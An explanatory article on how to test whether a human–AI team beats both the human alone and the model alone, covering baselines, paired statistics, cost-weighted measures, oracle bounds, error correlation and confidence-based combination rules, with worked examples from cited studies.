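# Testing whether a human–AI team outperforms both the human alone and the model alone

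## What it means for a team to beat both of its members

Human–AI complementarity means that a team makes better decisions than either its human member or its AI member would make alone. The decisions can be about anything with an answer that someone can eventually check, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a sentence is true, or how many coats a shop should order. A team is any arrangement that turns human and AI judgements into one decision. A doctor and a program are a team if the doctor glances at the program's suggestion before deciding, or if the doctor reads only the scans that the program passes on.

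A test of complementarity needs three scores, on the same measure and on comparable cases. The human-alone score comes from people who decide without the AI. The AI-alone score is what the system would earn if every one of its answers stood as the final decision. The team score comes from the decisions that the whole arrangement produces. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, condense the comparison into one number, the complementarity effect. When higher scores are better, it is

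CE = team − max(human, AI)

where max(human, AI) is the higher of the two solo scores. A positive effect is complementarity. Zero or less means that dropping one member would have done at least as well.

Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 imaginary cases. The AI gets 13 wrong, the human 15 and the team 9. The AI is the better single member, so the effect is the team's improvement over the AI, which is 13 − 9 = 4 cases, or 16 percentage points of accuracy (64% against 48%). The team's improvement over the human is 6 cases, or 24 points.

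That larger figure measures augmentation, which requires only that the team beat the human alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define complementarity with two separate inequalities, which require the team to beat both the AI alone and the human alone. Many experiments can't show whether a team achieved complementarity or only augmentation, because they didn't record how the AI performed alone. Of the 1,955 effect sizes that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled from experiments with generative AI, only 171 came with an AI-alone score.

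The vocabulary comes from research on human–computer interaction. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) argued for "complementary performance", in which a team outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. They had reviewed earlier experiments in which AI explanations improved people's decisions compared with those of unaided people. In one of those experiments, on spotting deceptive reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with help, which was still below the 87.0% the AI scored by itself. Hemmer and colleagues later formalized complementary performance as a strict inequality on average error and defined the effect as a quantity. Other authors call it "synergy".

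### Birds and hotel reviews

One experimental design has produced both outcomes. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave online workers 30 items each to classify, with 25 people in each condition. One task used photographs of birds from ten classes, and another task used genuine and fake hotel reviews. One group worked unaided. Another saw the AI's answer to every item and, on ten items of a type the AI handled badly, a warning that gave its accuracy on that type. The researchers simulated the AI, fixing its answers so that it got 22 of every 30 items right in every task. The accuracies in the table come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), and the last two columns, added here, give the differences in percentage points.

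| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus human | Complementarity effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |

The hotel reviews show the larger improvement over unaided people but no complementarity. Someone who measured only the humans and the teams would have concluded that teams were more useful for the reviews.

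The two tasks had different results because the warnings affected people differently. With the birds, the warnings helped people overrule the AI on two species of woodpecker that they could tell apart well without it. With the reviews, the warnings made no significant difference on the flagged items, and the gain came mostly from people accepting the AI's answers more often on the others. The lack of a significant effect on flagged reviews is a little odd, since a review had only two possible labels. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on the ten flagged reviews and accepted it on the other twenty would have got 26 out of 30 right, or 87%.

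Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize more generally that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The bird and review tasks both fit this hypothesis. Cabrera and colleagues' remaining task, labelling satellite images, fits less well. People scored about 90% alone, far above the AI, and its help made no significant difference to their score.

### When each standard matters

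Augmentation may be enough where the law, ethics or safety requires a person to make the decision. A judge cannot let a program make a bail ruling, so the program is useful if judges decide better with its estimate than without it. If a similar rule covered hotel reviews, the team would be worth using because its 69% beats the 55% that people score alone.

Without such a rule, the alternative to the 69% team is a 73% AI that needs no staff, and on performance alone there is no reason to pay for the team. Complementarity is the standard that justifies using a team over its better member. The two standards give different results in practice. Across the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, teams on average did better than the humans alone but worse than the better single member.

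Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity is purely relative, so a team can have it and still perform poorly. For example, a team that is right 40% of the time has it if its members alone are right only 30% and 35% of the time. Complementarity is also a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't reflect the size of the gain or the time and effort needed to achieve it. A gain of a tenth of a point that doubles decision time counts the same as a large gain that requires nothing extra.

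### Assistance and routing

In assistance, the AI gives a person advice or evidence and the person makes the final decision, as when a driver looks at the satnav's suggested route and then chooses a road. In routing, a rule determines case by case whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. In a postal sorting office, for example, a machine handles the envelopes it can read with high confidence and a clerk handles the rest.

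*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) calls routing "hybridisation" and uses it to check whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. The researchers ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and used the share of remaining verdicts that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence. When confidence was above 0.62, they kept the AI's verdict. For the remaining 280 of the 1,918 sentences, they used the majority verdict of human raters instead. They later combined the two forms by giving raters AI-gathered evidence for the sentences routed to them.

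Simple routing leaves both members' answers unchanged, so an evaluator can collect human and AI answers separately and calculate the team's score afterwards. But assistance changes the person's answers, so the evaluator can measure the team's score only by testing people who have seen the advice. The final decision may be one that neither member would have reached alone.

### How far to trust a difference in scores

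Each score above would have been somewhat different with other cases or, for the humans and teams, other people. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score is then an estimate of how the system would do on that whole population, and statistical methods can estimate the size of the likely error.

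Suppose an AI alone gets 150 of 200 cases right (75%) and a team gets 160 right (80%). The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the population score it estimates. For a share s correct on n independent cases, it is √(s(1−s)/n), which gives 3.1 percentage points for the AI and 2.8 for the team. If the two scores came from separate sets of cases, the standard error of their difference would be √(3.1² + 2.8²), or 4.2 points.

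A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of an estimate. Intervals built this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. Here the interval is 5 ± 8.2, from −3.2 to +13.2 points, so the data are compatible with a team much better than the AI or slightly worse.

But the team and the AI worked on the same 200 cases, so an evaluator can get a more precise estimate from a paired comparison, which analyses the differences case by case. Suppose both were right on 145 cases and both wrong on 35. Those 180 cases add nothing to the difference between them. On the other 20, called discordant cases, only one was right: the team on 15 and the AI on 5. The difference is still 5 points, but its standard error falls to 2.2 and the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 9.3. Miller calls this reduction "free". It occurs whenever the two decision-makers tend to find the same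 cases easy or hard.

The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if an assumed statistical model were true, usually one with no real difference. If neither the team nor the AI were better, each discordant case would be as likely to go either way as a coin toss. Twenty tosses split 15 to 5 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, so p = 0.04. Researchers choose a significance threshold beforehand, most often 0.05, and call a difference statistically significant when p falls below it. The team's advantage over the AI is therefore significant, but complementarity also requires the team to beat the human. Statisticians use a min test to test both requirements together.

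A p-value of 0.04 does not mean a 4% chance that the team is no better, and it does not measure how large or useful the gain is. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on how people read such results, found that readers make fewer mistakes with estimates and intervals than with significance tests, although many still overstate how certain an interval is.

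### Three claims in one sentence

"The team beats both of its members" can stand for any of three claims, which call for different evidence:

1. The team scored higher in this sample.
2. The team is better on average in the population from which the sample came.
3. The team is better in most runs, tasks or people, where a run is one complete repetition of the evaluation with a new random seed, data split or model sample.

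Claim 1 is arithmetic on recorded results. Inferring claim 2 from it requires the statistics just described. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction for AI tests in a 2026 publication. In Executive Gov's summary, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across a broader population of similar questions.

On the bird task, claim 1 clearly holds, since the team scored 90%, compared with 81% for unaided people and 73% for the AI. Claim 2 is less certain, because Cabrera and colleagues estimated the team's gain over unaided people at between 0 and 16 points, with p = 0.048, just under the 0.05 threshold. The AI's 73% was fixed by the design, so their tests compared only groups of people. On claim 3, the design produced complementarity in one of three tasks.

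Either of claims 2 and 3 can also be true without the other. A team that gains 1 point in eight runs out of ten and loses 10 points in the other two is better in most runs but 1.2 points worse on average. In the opposite case, two people might score 60 and 80 alone while an AI scores 70. If the weaker person copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 70 and 80. The team average is then 75, against 70 for the humans alone and 70 for the AI, a complementarity effect of +5. Yet neither person did better than the higher of their own solo score and the AI's.

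*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes this trap and checks for it in a classroom experiment where 69 participants played stock-ordering games for three products. The "human alone" players saw the recommendation of a conventional ordering formula. The team players also saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning. Averaged over the three games, teams earned a normalised profit of 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of human and AI, a difference of 0.050 (p = 0.0001). This strongly supports claim 2, at least for these games.

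The results are more mixed when each player's performance with the AI is compared with the better of that player's solo performance and the AI's. No player tried the same game both with and without the language model, so the experimenters inferred these personal effects by comparing groups. The average effect was 0.048 in one game, −0.012 in another and 0.022 in the third, and only the 0.048 had a confidence interval that excluded zero. The mean of the three is about 0.019, less than half of the headline effect. The experimenters also calculated that at least 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9% of players in the three games, respectively, must have beaten both benchmarks. The true shares may be higher, but only one of these minimums is above half, and its confidence interval starts at 36%, so the experiment does not establish whether the team was better for most people.

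## Choosing the human, the model and the measure to compare against

The complementarity effect is measured against the better solo score, so choosing a weak human or AI baseline can produce complementarity without improving the team.

Data from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) show how easily this happens. One of the paper's datasets, CulturalBench, has 1,227 items, each asking which of the proposed answers to a question about some culture are true. Three unaided people and two AI models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered each item. The researchers then formed teams by routing, using one person's answer in some teams and the vote of all three in others. The table shows the best of three routing rules for each team.

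| Team | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Complementarity effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater and Gemini | 60.2% | 67.0% | 68.2% | +1.2 |
| Three raters and Gemini | 71.0% | 67.0% | 70.0% | −1.0 |
| One rater and Sonnet | 60.2% | 72.8% | 73.5% | +0.7 |
| Three raters and Sonnet | 71.0% | 72.8% | 74.3% | +1.5 |

Each row compares the same number of people with and without the model. With Gemini, a single rater gains from the routing, but three raters do better without it. An evaluator who compared the three-rater Gemini team with the average single rater would report an effect of +3.0 instead of −1.0, because the team would have three raters' votes and the human baseline only one.

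### How many people, and which ones

Suppose three people answer a two-option question, each is right with probability p, and they err independently. Their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p is 60%, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of seven is right 71.0% of the time. Majority voting raised the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers from 75.1% to 80.6%. The gain on CulturalBench was larger than the formula predicts, probably because its items have many possible wrong answers and people who are wrong seldom choose the same one.

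Shi and colleagues ran into this problem on one dataset, where answers collected before they built their rating platform raised the unaided panel to 7.26 people per question, compared with about 3.15 in the assisted panels. The unaided humans looked better only because more of them voted, which reversed the apparent effect of assistance. The researchers removed the extra answers and published the mistake as a warning.

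Using a majority vote instead of the average individual score as the human baseline can also change which member the team has to beat. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people and GPT-5-mini on 60 items from Hidden Agenda, a deception-detection dataset. The average individual scored 77.8%, the AI 81.7% and the human majority 83.3%. So the AI is the better member if one person does the job, but a panel that votes beats the AI by one item. Voting doesn't always raise human accuracy. On another deception dataset, for example, individuals averaged 43.8% and the majority scored 42.2%.

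The best individual is a stricter baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan research experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the human baseline. This standard is demanding, and no single expert may perform at that level. If two experts each solve 60% of tasks independently, the best attempt succeeds on 84% of them. An evaluator who wants to compare against the best person, rather than the best attempt, should use earlier cases to identify that person, since the top scorer in any one test has usually had some luck. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to justify summarizing human performance with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model.

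Which people to test depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which makes sense for comparing AI with people in general. But a hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists should use an AI has to compare the team with radiologists.

"Alone" also needs a definition. The inventory players who worked alone still had their ordering formula, and the *TasteVal* experts had an AI system to write their code. Both setups are reasonable as long as "alone" means without the AI being tested, and the other tools stay the same with and without it.

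### The average person and each person

When the scores are averages over people, a positive effect shows population-level complementarity. Individual-level complementarity applies the same test to each person, and *AI Agents for Inventory Control* writes the individual effect as

CEᵢ = teamᵢ − max(humanᵢ, AI)

A group can show a positive population-level effect without any positive individual effects if weaker people copy the AI and stronger ones ignore it. If four people score 50, 60, 80 and 90 alone and an AI scores 72, they score 72, 72, 80 and 90 with it. Their mean rises from 70 to 78.5, so the population-level effect is 78.5 − 72 = +6.5. Every individual effect is zero, because each person only matches the better of their own score and the AI's.

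The maximum of the means averages the human scores before choosing the better member, while the mean of the maxima chooses the better member for each person and then averages. Each person's maximum is at least their own score and at least the AI's, so the mean of the maxima is at least the mean human score and at least the AI's score, and can never be lower than the maximum of the means. The two are equal only when everyone scores at least as high as the AI or everyone scores no higher than it. Here the mean of the maxima is 78.5 and the maximum of the means is 72. The gap is the two strongest people's leads over the AI, averaged over all four people: (8 + 18) / 4 = 6.5.

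A team average between 72 and 78.5 would give a positive population-level effect but a negative average individual effect. If the four people averaged 75 with the AI, for example, the effects would be +3 and −3.5. An employer might reasonably care about the second figure, because it could get an average of 78.5 without any collaboration by giving the two weaker people's work to the AI and letting the other two work alone, provided it knew which two were weaker.

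Noise in people's scores biases individual benchmarks upward. Suppose everyone's true accuracy is 70%, the same as the AI's, and each person answers 20 cases alone. Some will score 80% by luck and others 60%. Taking the better of each person's score and the AI's 70% keeps the high scores but replaces the low ones with 70%. The average benchmark is then about 4 points too high, so working with the AI appears to reduce accuracy even when it has no effect.

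A benchmark can also use the better member on each case. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses this benchmark and proves by the same argument that it is never easier to beat than the usual one. He also shows that no team that only picks one member's answer on each case can beat it. It is therefore more useful as a ceiling than as a baseline, since people deciding whether to use a team can't know in advance which member will be right.

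### Which AI, and with what help

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found that human–AI combinations beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations where the human was stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was stronger, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). A new model release could therefore reverse a result even if the people and the task stayed the same.

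The choice of model can change whether a team has to beat the human or the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models. People alone got 55.5% right, Llama-3.1-8B alone got 39% and GPT-4o alone got 71%. On average, teams with Llama did better than people alone and teams with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, so both beat the stronger of their two baselines.

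Their "AI synergy" score, however, measures augmentation, the gain over people working alone. They estimate this gain at 16 points with Llama and 24 with GPT-4o. Adding it to the 55.5% that people score alone puts the teams at about 71.5% and 79.5%, though these figures are rough because the estimates adjust for question difficulty. The complementarity effect is then about 16 points with Llama and only 8 or 9 with GPT-4o. The team with the stronger model scores higher, but it improves less on its better member. Both models date from 2024, and a current model that got 95% of these questions right would leave a team at most 5 points to gain. A claim of complementarity holds for the model version tested, so a report should name that version.

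The model's prompt also affects the comparison. In 1,141 of the 1,227 CulturalBench items, exactly one answer was true. Among the items where Sonnet and the human panel disagreed, the humans were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times when Sonnet had marked several answers true. When it had marked exactly one, Sonnet was right 133 times and the humans 20. So a good part of what people contributed may have been the hunch that such questions usually have one answer. Telling Sonnet this in the prompt might have left people with less to add.

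Unequal access to tools can also distort the comparison. On a set of fact-finding questions, Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The assisted panels scored 53.3%, against 80.4% for unaided panels and 81.2% for Sonnet alone. But Sonnet could search the web only when it answered alone. The team's 28-point deficit relative to Sonnet therefore combines the effect of working together with the effect of Sonnet losing web access. It is also unclear whether the raters could search the web, because most of the instructions didn't cover this.

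Equal information need not rule out a legitimate human advantage. Hemmer and colleagues identify differences in information as one of two main sources of complementarity, along with differences in capability. A doctor who can see that a patient is limping has a legitimate advantage if the AI could not have been given that information. But if the limp is already in the notes and the evaluator left the notes out of the prompt, the doctor's advantage comes from the experiment and would disappear in a sensible deployment.

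Comparable effort is harder to define. Xu, Dahmani and their co-authors took the AI's answer by vote over 20 samples, and Shi and colleagues used five samples. If the team draws on a 20-sample vote, the AI alone should get the same vote rather than a single attempt. The AI's 20 samples need not be matched with 20 people, since they cost far less than human answers. One workable rule is to spend the same amount on each, so the money the team spends on a person's time could buy more samples or longer reasoning for the AI alone.

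### What counts as better

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but in disease screening a missed illness is usually worse than a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of ill people a decision-maker correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people the decision-maker correctly clears.

In this example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The human has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and the AI has 85% for both. Campagner and colleagues analyse two simple rules for combining such members. One flags a patient only if both members classify the patient as ill, and the other flags a patient if either does. The table uses their baseline assumption that the two members err independently among the ill and among the healthy. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed illness as a loss of 20.

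| Decision-maker | Missed illnesses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 20 | 180 | 80.0% | 580 |
| AI alone | 15 | 135 | 85.0% | 435 |
| Team: both say yes | 32 | 27 | 94.1% | 667 |
| Team: either says yes | 3 | 288 | 70.9% | 348 |

The team that needs two yeses is easily the most accurate, but its total error, weighted by seriousness, is higher than either member's because it misses almost a third of the ill. The other team has the lowest accuracy in the table and the lowest weighted error. If a missed illness counted as less than about 6 false alarms, the first team would have the lowest weighted error as well. If it counted as between about 6 and 13, the AI alone would have the lowest weighted error and neither team would show complementarity.

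The mix of patients matters as much as the costs. If 900 of the 1,000 patients are ill, the two teams swap accuracies. If 500 are ill, each team is 82.5% accurate, below the AI's 85%.

Medical AI systems often produce a score, which a threshold turns into yes or no. The AI baseline should use a threshold that suits the measure used for the comparison. Suppose a lower threshold gave this AI a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. It would then miss 5 illnesses and raise 270 false alarms, for a total cost of 370 units. The lower-cost team's advantage over the AI would shrink from 87 units to 22.

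In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) tested this trade-off with 78 professional annotators, who marked faces in videos for blurring. One missed face can reveal a person's identity, so sensitivity mattered most. A third of the annotators had no AI, a third had a "restrained" AI that suggested only faces it was confident about, and a third had a "zealous" AI that also suggested doubtful ones. The two AIs scored about the same on a standard measure that balances misses against false alarms, but annotators using the zealous AI had higher sensitivity and worked faster than those using the restrained one. Annotators could delete a false face from a whole clip with two clicks, whereas adding a missed one could mean adjusting a box in frame after frame.

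The comparison should include time because people's time is often the main resource a team uses. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in completion time did not consistently improve accuracy. They also found that errors shifted from one kind to another, which overall accuracy can hide. When raters judged detailed plans for a household robot, two forms of AI assistance lowered their accuracy on unsafe plans from 89.7% to 81.2% and 84.9%, but raised it on safe plans.

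All these measures depend on the reference answers. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, but up to 10% of those labels could still be wrong, and many teams differ from their members by only 1 or 2 points. If a tenth of the labels on a two-option task are wrong at random, a true gap of 5 points is measured as 4. Errors that resemble one member's mistakes are worse, because they can reverse the ranking. If the people who wrote the labels share a misconception with the people in the experiment, the humans get credit for it and the AI loses points for correct answers.

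Some labels depend on information that nobody in the experiment has. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, the task is to judge which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. In one item, the AI assistants criticized a reply for mentioning a movie without apparent reason, and all the assisted raters chose the other reply. The user had preferred the reply that mentioned the movie, quite possibly because the movie had come up earlier in the conversation, which the raters could not see.

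Scoring rules can also favour one side. Jain and colleagues counted a human's "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, but left the AI's badly formatted outputs out of its vote. Shi and colleagues' scoring program at first accepted CulturalBench answers only in one strict format and silently dropped the rest. It dropped 25.8% of the unaided ratings, but only 0.08% of those from one assisted group, whose interface kept answers in the required format. This accounted for most of that group's apparent advantage on the dataset.

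## Measuring how much room for gain there is

A team can beat its better member only by correctly answering some of the cases that member gets wrong. How often the other member could help depends on how much their mistakes overlap, which their separate accuracy scores don't show. So an evaluator has to score the human and the AI on every case and count four outcomes: both right, both wrong, only the human right, and only the AI right.

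Shi and colleagues counted these outcomes for 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items resemble the work of overseeing AI systems, such as judging whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The human answer to each item is the vote of three unaided raters, and the AI answer is Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
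| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Human wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Taking the human's answer over the AI's would correct an error in the 12.7% of cases where only the human is right (the opportunity) and introduce one in the 15.5% where only the AI is right (the risk).

An oracle is an imaginary router that picks a correct answer whenever either member has one. It fails only when both are wrong, so here it would score 78.0%. Its advantage over each member follows from three sums:

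human = both right + opportunity

AI = both right + risk

oracle = both right + opportunity + risk

The oracle therefore beats the human by the risk and beats the AI by the opportunity. The better member is the one with less ground to make up, so

oracle − max(human, AI) = min(opportunity, risk)

which is 12.7 points here. The same sums show why accuracy scores are not enough. They fix the difference between risk and opportunity (65.3 − 62.5 = 2.8 points) but not the size of either. With the same two scores, the opportunity could have been zero, if Sonnet had been right on every item the humans got right, or as high as 34.7%, if the humans had been right on every item Sonnet got wrong.

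The room for gain varies a great deal between tasks. The next table covers four of the datasets and includes only the items that Shi and colleagues held back for testing. Opportunity and risk are the oracle's score minus each team member's score.

| Dataset and question | Human | AI | Oracle | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench: should the robot do this task? | 84.7% | 78.3% | 88.3% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
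| Liar's Bench: is this message deceptive? | 46.9% | 46.6% | 61.5% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| Attune: which reply did the user prefer? | 46.1% | 53.4% | 70.4% | 17.0% | 24.3% |
| Diff-Aware: questions on bias and fairness | 37.9% | 84.5% | 91.4% | 6.9% | 53.5% |

On SafeAgentBench, humans alone outperform the model alone, so the risk limits the possible gain. Even an oracle would add only 3.6 points to the humans' solo score.

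The opportunity can be large even when the human knows nothing useful. On a yes-or-no task, a coin toss would be right on half of the AI's errors. On Liar's Bench that would give an opportunity of 26.7%, far more than the raters' 14.9%, but no real router could predict when the coin was right. A team can use the opportunity only if something observable distinguishes the cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong. Some of the human advantage can be identified this way. On household tasks with explicit instructions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet had the advantage by 15 to 1.

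The 12.7% is also probably higher than it would be on a typical oversight task, because Shi and colleagues chose datasets that left room for gain. They reviewed more than forty benchmarks and considered only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. For example, they rejected a benchmark on detecting backdoors in code because the model already scored 95.8%.

### Adding the final decision

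When an AI assists a person, there is a third answer to score, the person's final decision. The team can then score higher than the oracle, because the person may end up with a right answer that neither the person nor the AI had at first. Campagner and colleagues record whether the human's initial answer, the AI's answer and the final decision are each right, and write the results as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This gives eight possible patterns.

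The counts below come from two of their clinical studies, in which clinicians gave an initial answer, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final decision. In one, 12 radiologists used a simulated AI to classify knee lesions on MRI scans. In the other, 21 endoscopists used a real AI to diagnose colorectal lesions from video clips.

| Pattern | Human at first | AI | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal |
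|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

As in any paired comparison, only the discordant cases count. The team gains on the AI in patterns 001 and 101 and loses to it in 010 and 110. Likewise, it gains on the unaided human in 001 and 011 and loses in 100 and 110. If n stands for the number of cases with a given pattern, then

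the team beats the AI when n(001) + n(101) > n(010) + n(110)

the team beats the human when n(001) + n(011) > n(100) + n(110)

Complementarity requires both conditions. Campagner and colleagues prove an equivalent pair of inequalities in their Theorem 4. The conditions are exact and hold however the human and AI errors are related, because they follow from counting alone.

In the knee study, the team gained on the human in 47 cases and lost in 32, so it finished 15 ahead. Against the AI it gained in 203 and lost in 249, so it finished 46 behind. The accuracies were 76.3% for the radiologists at first, 80.2% for the AI and 77.3% for the final decisions, which is augmentation without complementarity. The endoscopists met both conditions, with 76.9% at first, 72.9% for the AI and 80.2% at the end. (These are sample scores, and testing them for significance is a separate step. The knee counts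 also add up to 1,548, although 12 radiologists and the stated 120 lesions would give 1,440. They do reproduce the published accuracies.)

The conditions become simpler if people never abandon an answer that the AI shares. Patterns 001 and 110 are then empty, and complementarity requires only n(101) > n(010) and n(011) > n(100). People must be right more often than wrong when they keep their own answer over the AI's, and also when they switch to the AI's answer. The radiologists failed the first condition, with 202 right and 238 wrong when they kept their own answer, but met the second, with 46 right and 21 wrong when they switched.

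Campagner and colleagues attribute failures like this one to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness or ability to correct it. The knee counts don't seem to fit this explanation well, because the radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of the 507 cases where they and the AI differed. They kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right, but switched to the AI's answer in only 46 of the 284 cases where it was right. The team lost most of its possible gain by rejecting the AI's correct answers. Had the radiologists accepted 47 more of them, the team would have outperformed both the radiologists alone and the AI alone.

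### When errors overlap

If the human and the AI made their errors independently, the share of cases that both got wrong would be the product of their error rates. For Shi and colleagues' items, that is 37.5% × 34.7%, or 13.0%. The actual share is 22.0%, and the difference of 9.0 points is the excess joint error. With the two accuracies fixed, each point of excess joint error lowers both the opportunity and the risk by one point. The room for gain is therefore 12.7 points, instead of the 21.7 it would be if the errors were independent.

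The items that two AI models get right overlap more than the items that a model and a group of people get right. On the test items, the correlation in correctness was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that both are right on exactly the same items. An oracle that picks the right answer whenever either source has it would score 79.1% choosing between Sonnet and the people, and 74.9% choosing between the two models. The people were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

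Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, found a similar contrast with 4,800 photographs, many of them made hard to recognise by added noise. People chose a label and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while neural networks gave a probability for every label. The estimated correlation in underlying confidence was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. Because these are correlations between confidence scores, they aren't directly comparable with the 0.41 and 0.60 above. The paper also uses "complementarity" differently, to mean that a human–machine pair beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines.

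Their model gives a formula for how much correlation between the members reduces the gain from combining them. It assumes that the confidence scores follow normal distributions and that whoever combines them knows how reliable and how correlated the members are. Combining two equally good members multiplies the strength of the signal by √(2 / (1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. If each member is right 75% of the time on a two-option task, together they would reach 83.0% with no correlation, 79.0% with a correlation of 0.4 and 76.8% with 0.7, so at 0.7 even an ideal combination would gain less than 2 points.

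In the same model, when the members are unequal, more correlation lowers the pair's accuracy only while ρ is below the ratio of the weaker member's signal to the stronger's. Above that ratio, more correlation raises accuracy, because the weaker member's score is mostly useful for estimating the errors they share, which an ideal combiner can subtract. It seems unlikely that many people make that correction in their heads.

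### Why confidence is not enough

A team can use its room for gain only if it has some way of knowing which member to believe. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that the members' confidence is not a guaranteed guide. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions where each member gives a calibrated probability, meaning that among the cases to which a member assigns 90%, the answer is "yes" 90% of the time. A fixed rule that decides from these probabilities alone will, in some situation, be less accurate than the worse member, unless the rule essentially always follows the same member.

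An example with 150 cases shows how this can happen.

| Human's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Cases | True answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Both team members are calibrated. Each gives "yes" a 90% probability in 100 cases, of which 90 are "yes", and a 40% probability in the other 50, of which 20 are "yes". Each is right on 120 cases, or 80%. But whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong. Following the more confident member or averaging the two probabilities therefore gets only 110 cases right, or 73%. An oracle that always picked the correct member when they disagreed would get 130.

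The theorem has one exception. If a member is completely certain and calibrated, following that member is always safe, so a team can let one member decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. Being 95% certain isn't enough, because that probability may no longer be accurate once the team considers the other member's answer.

This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. Campagner and colleagues overstate it when they cite it as showing that complementarity is generally impossible for simple rules. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that let other methods succeed. The first is independent errors, which nobody can guarantee between a person and an AI, and the second is data on how the two behave together. In the example, a short record of past disagreements would show that the correct answer is always "no" when the two disagree. Steyvers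 and colleagues estimated the correlation from such data, using images with known labels, and *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts their method to language models in the same way.

### When both members have the same evidence

The human's and the model's errors often overlap because both draw on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI's marginal value as how much it can improve on the best decision the person could make alone. An accurate AI can have a marginal value near zero if the person already has the information it provides. Whether the person benefits also depends on how they use the advice. For example, a doctor may see an abnormal blood test, get a warning from an AI based on the same test, and treat the two as separate reasons to suspect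 a disease. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

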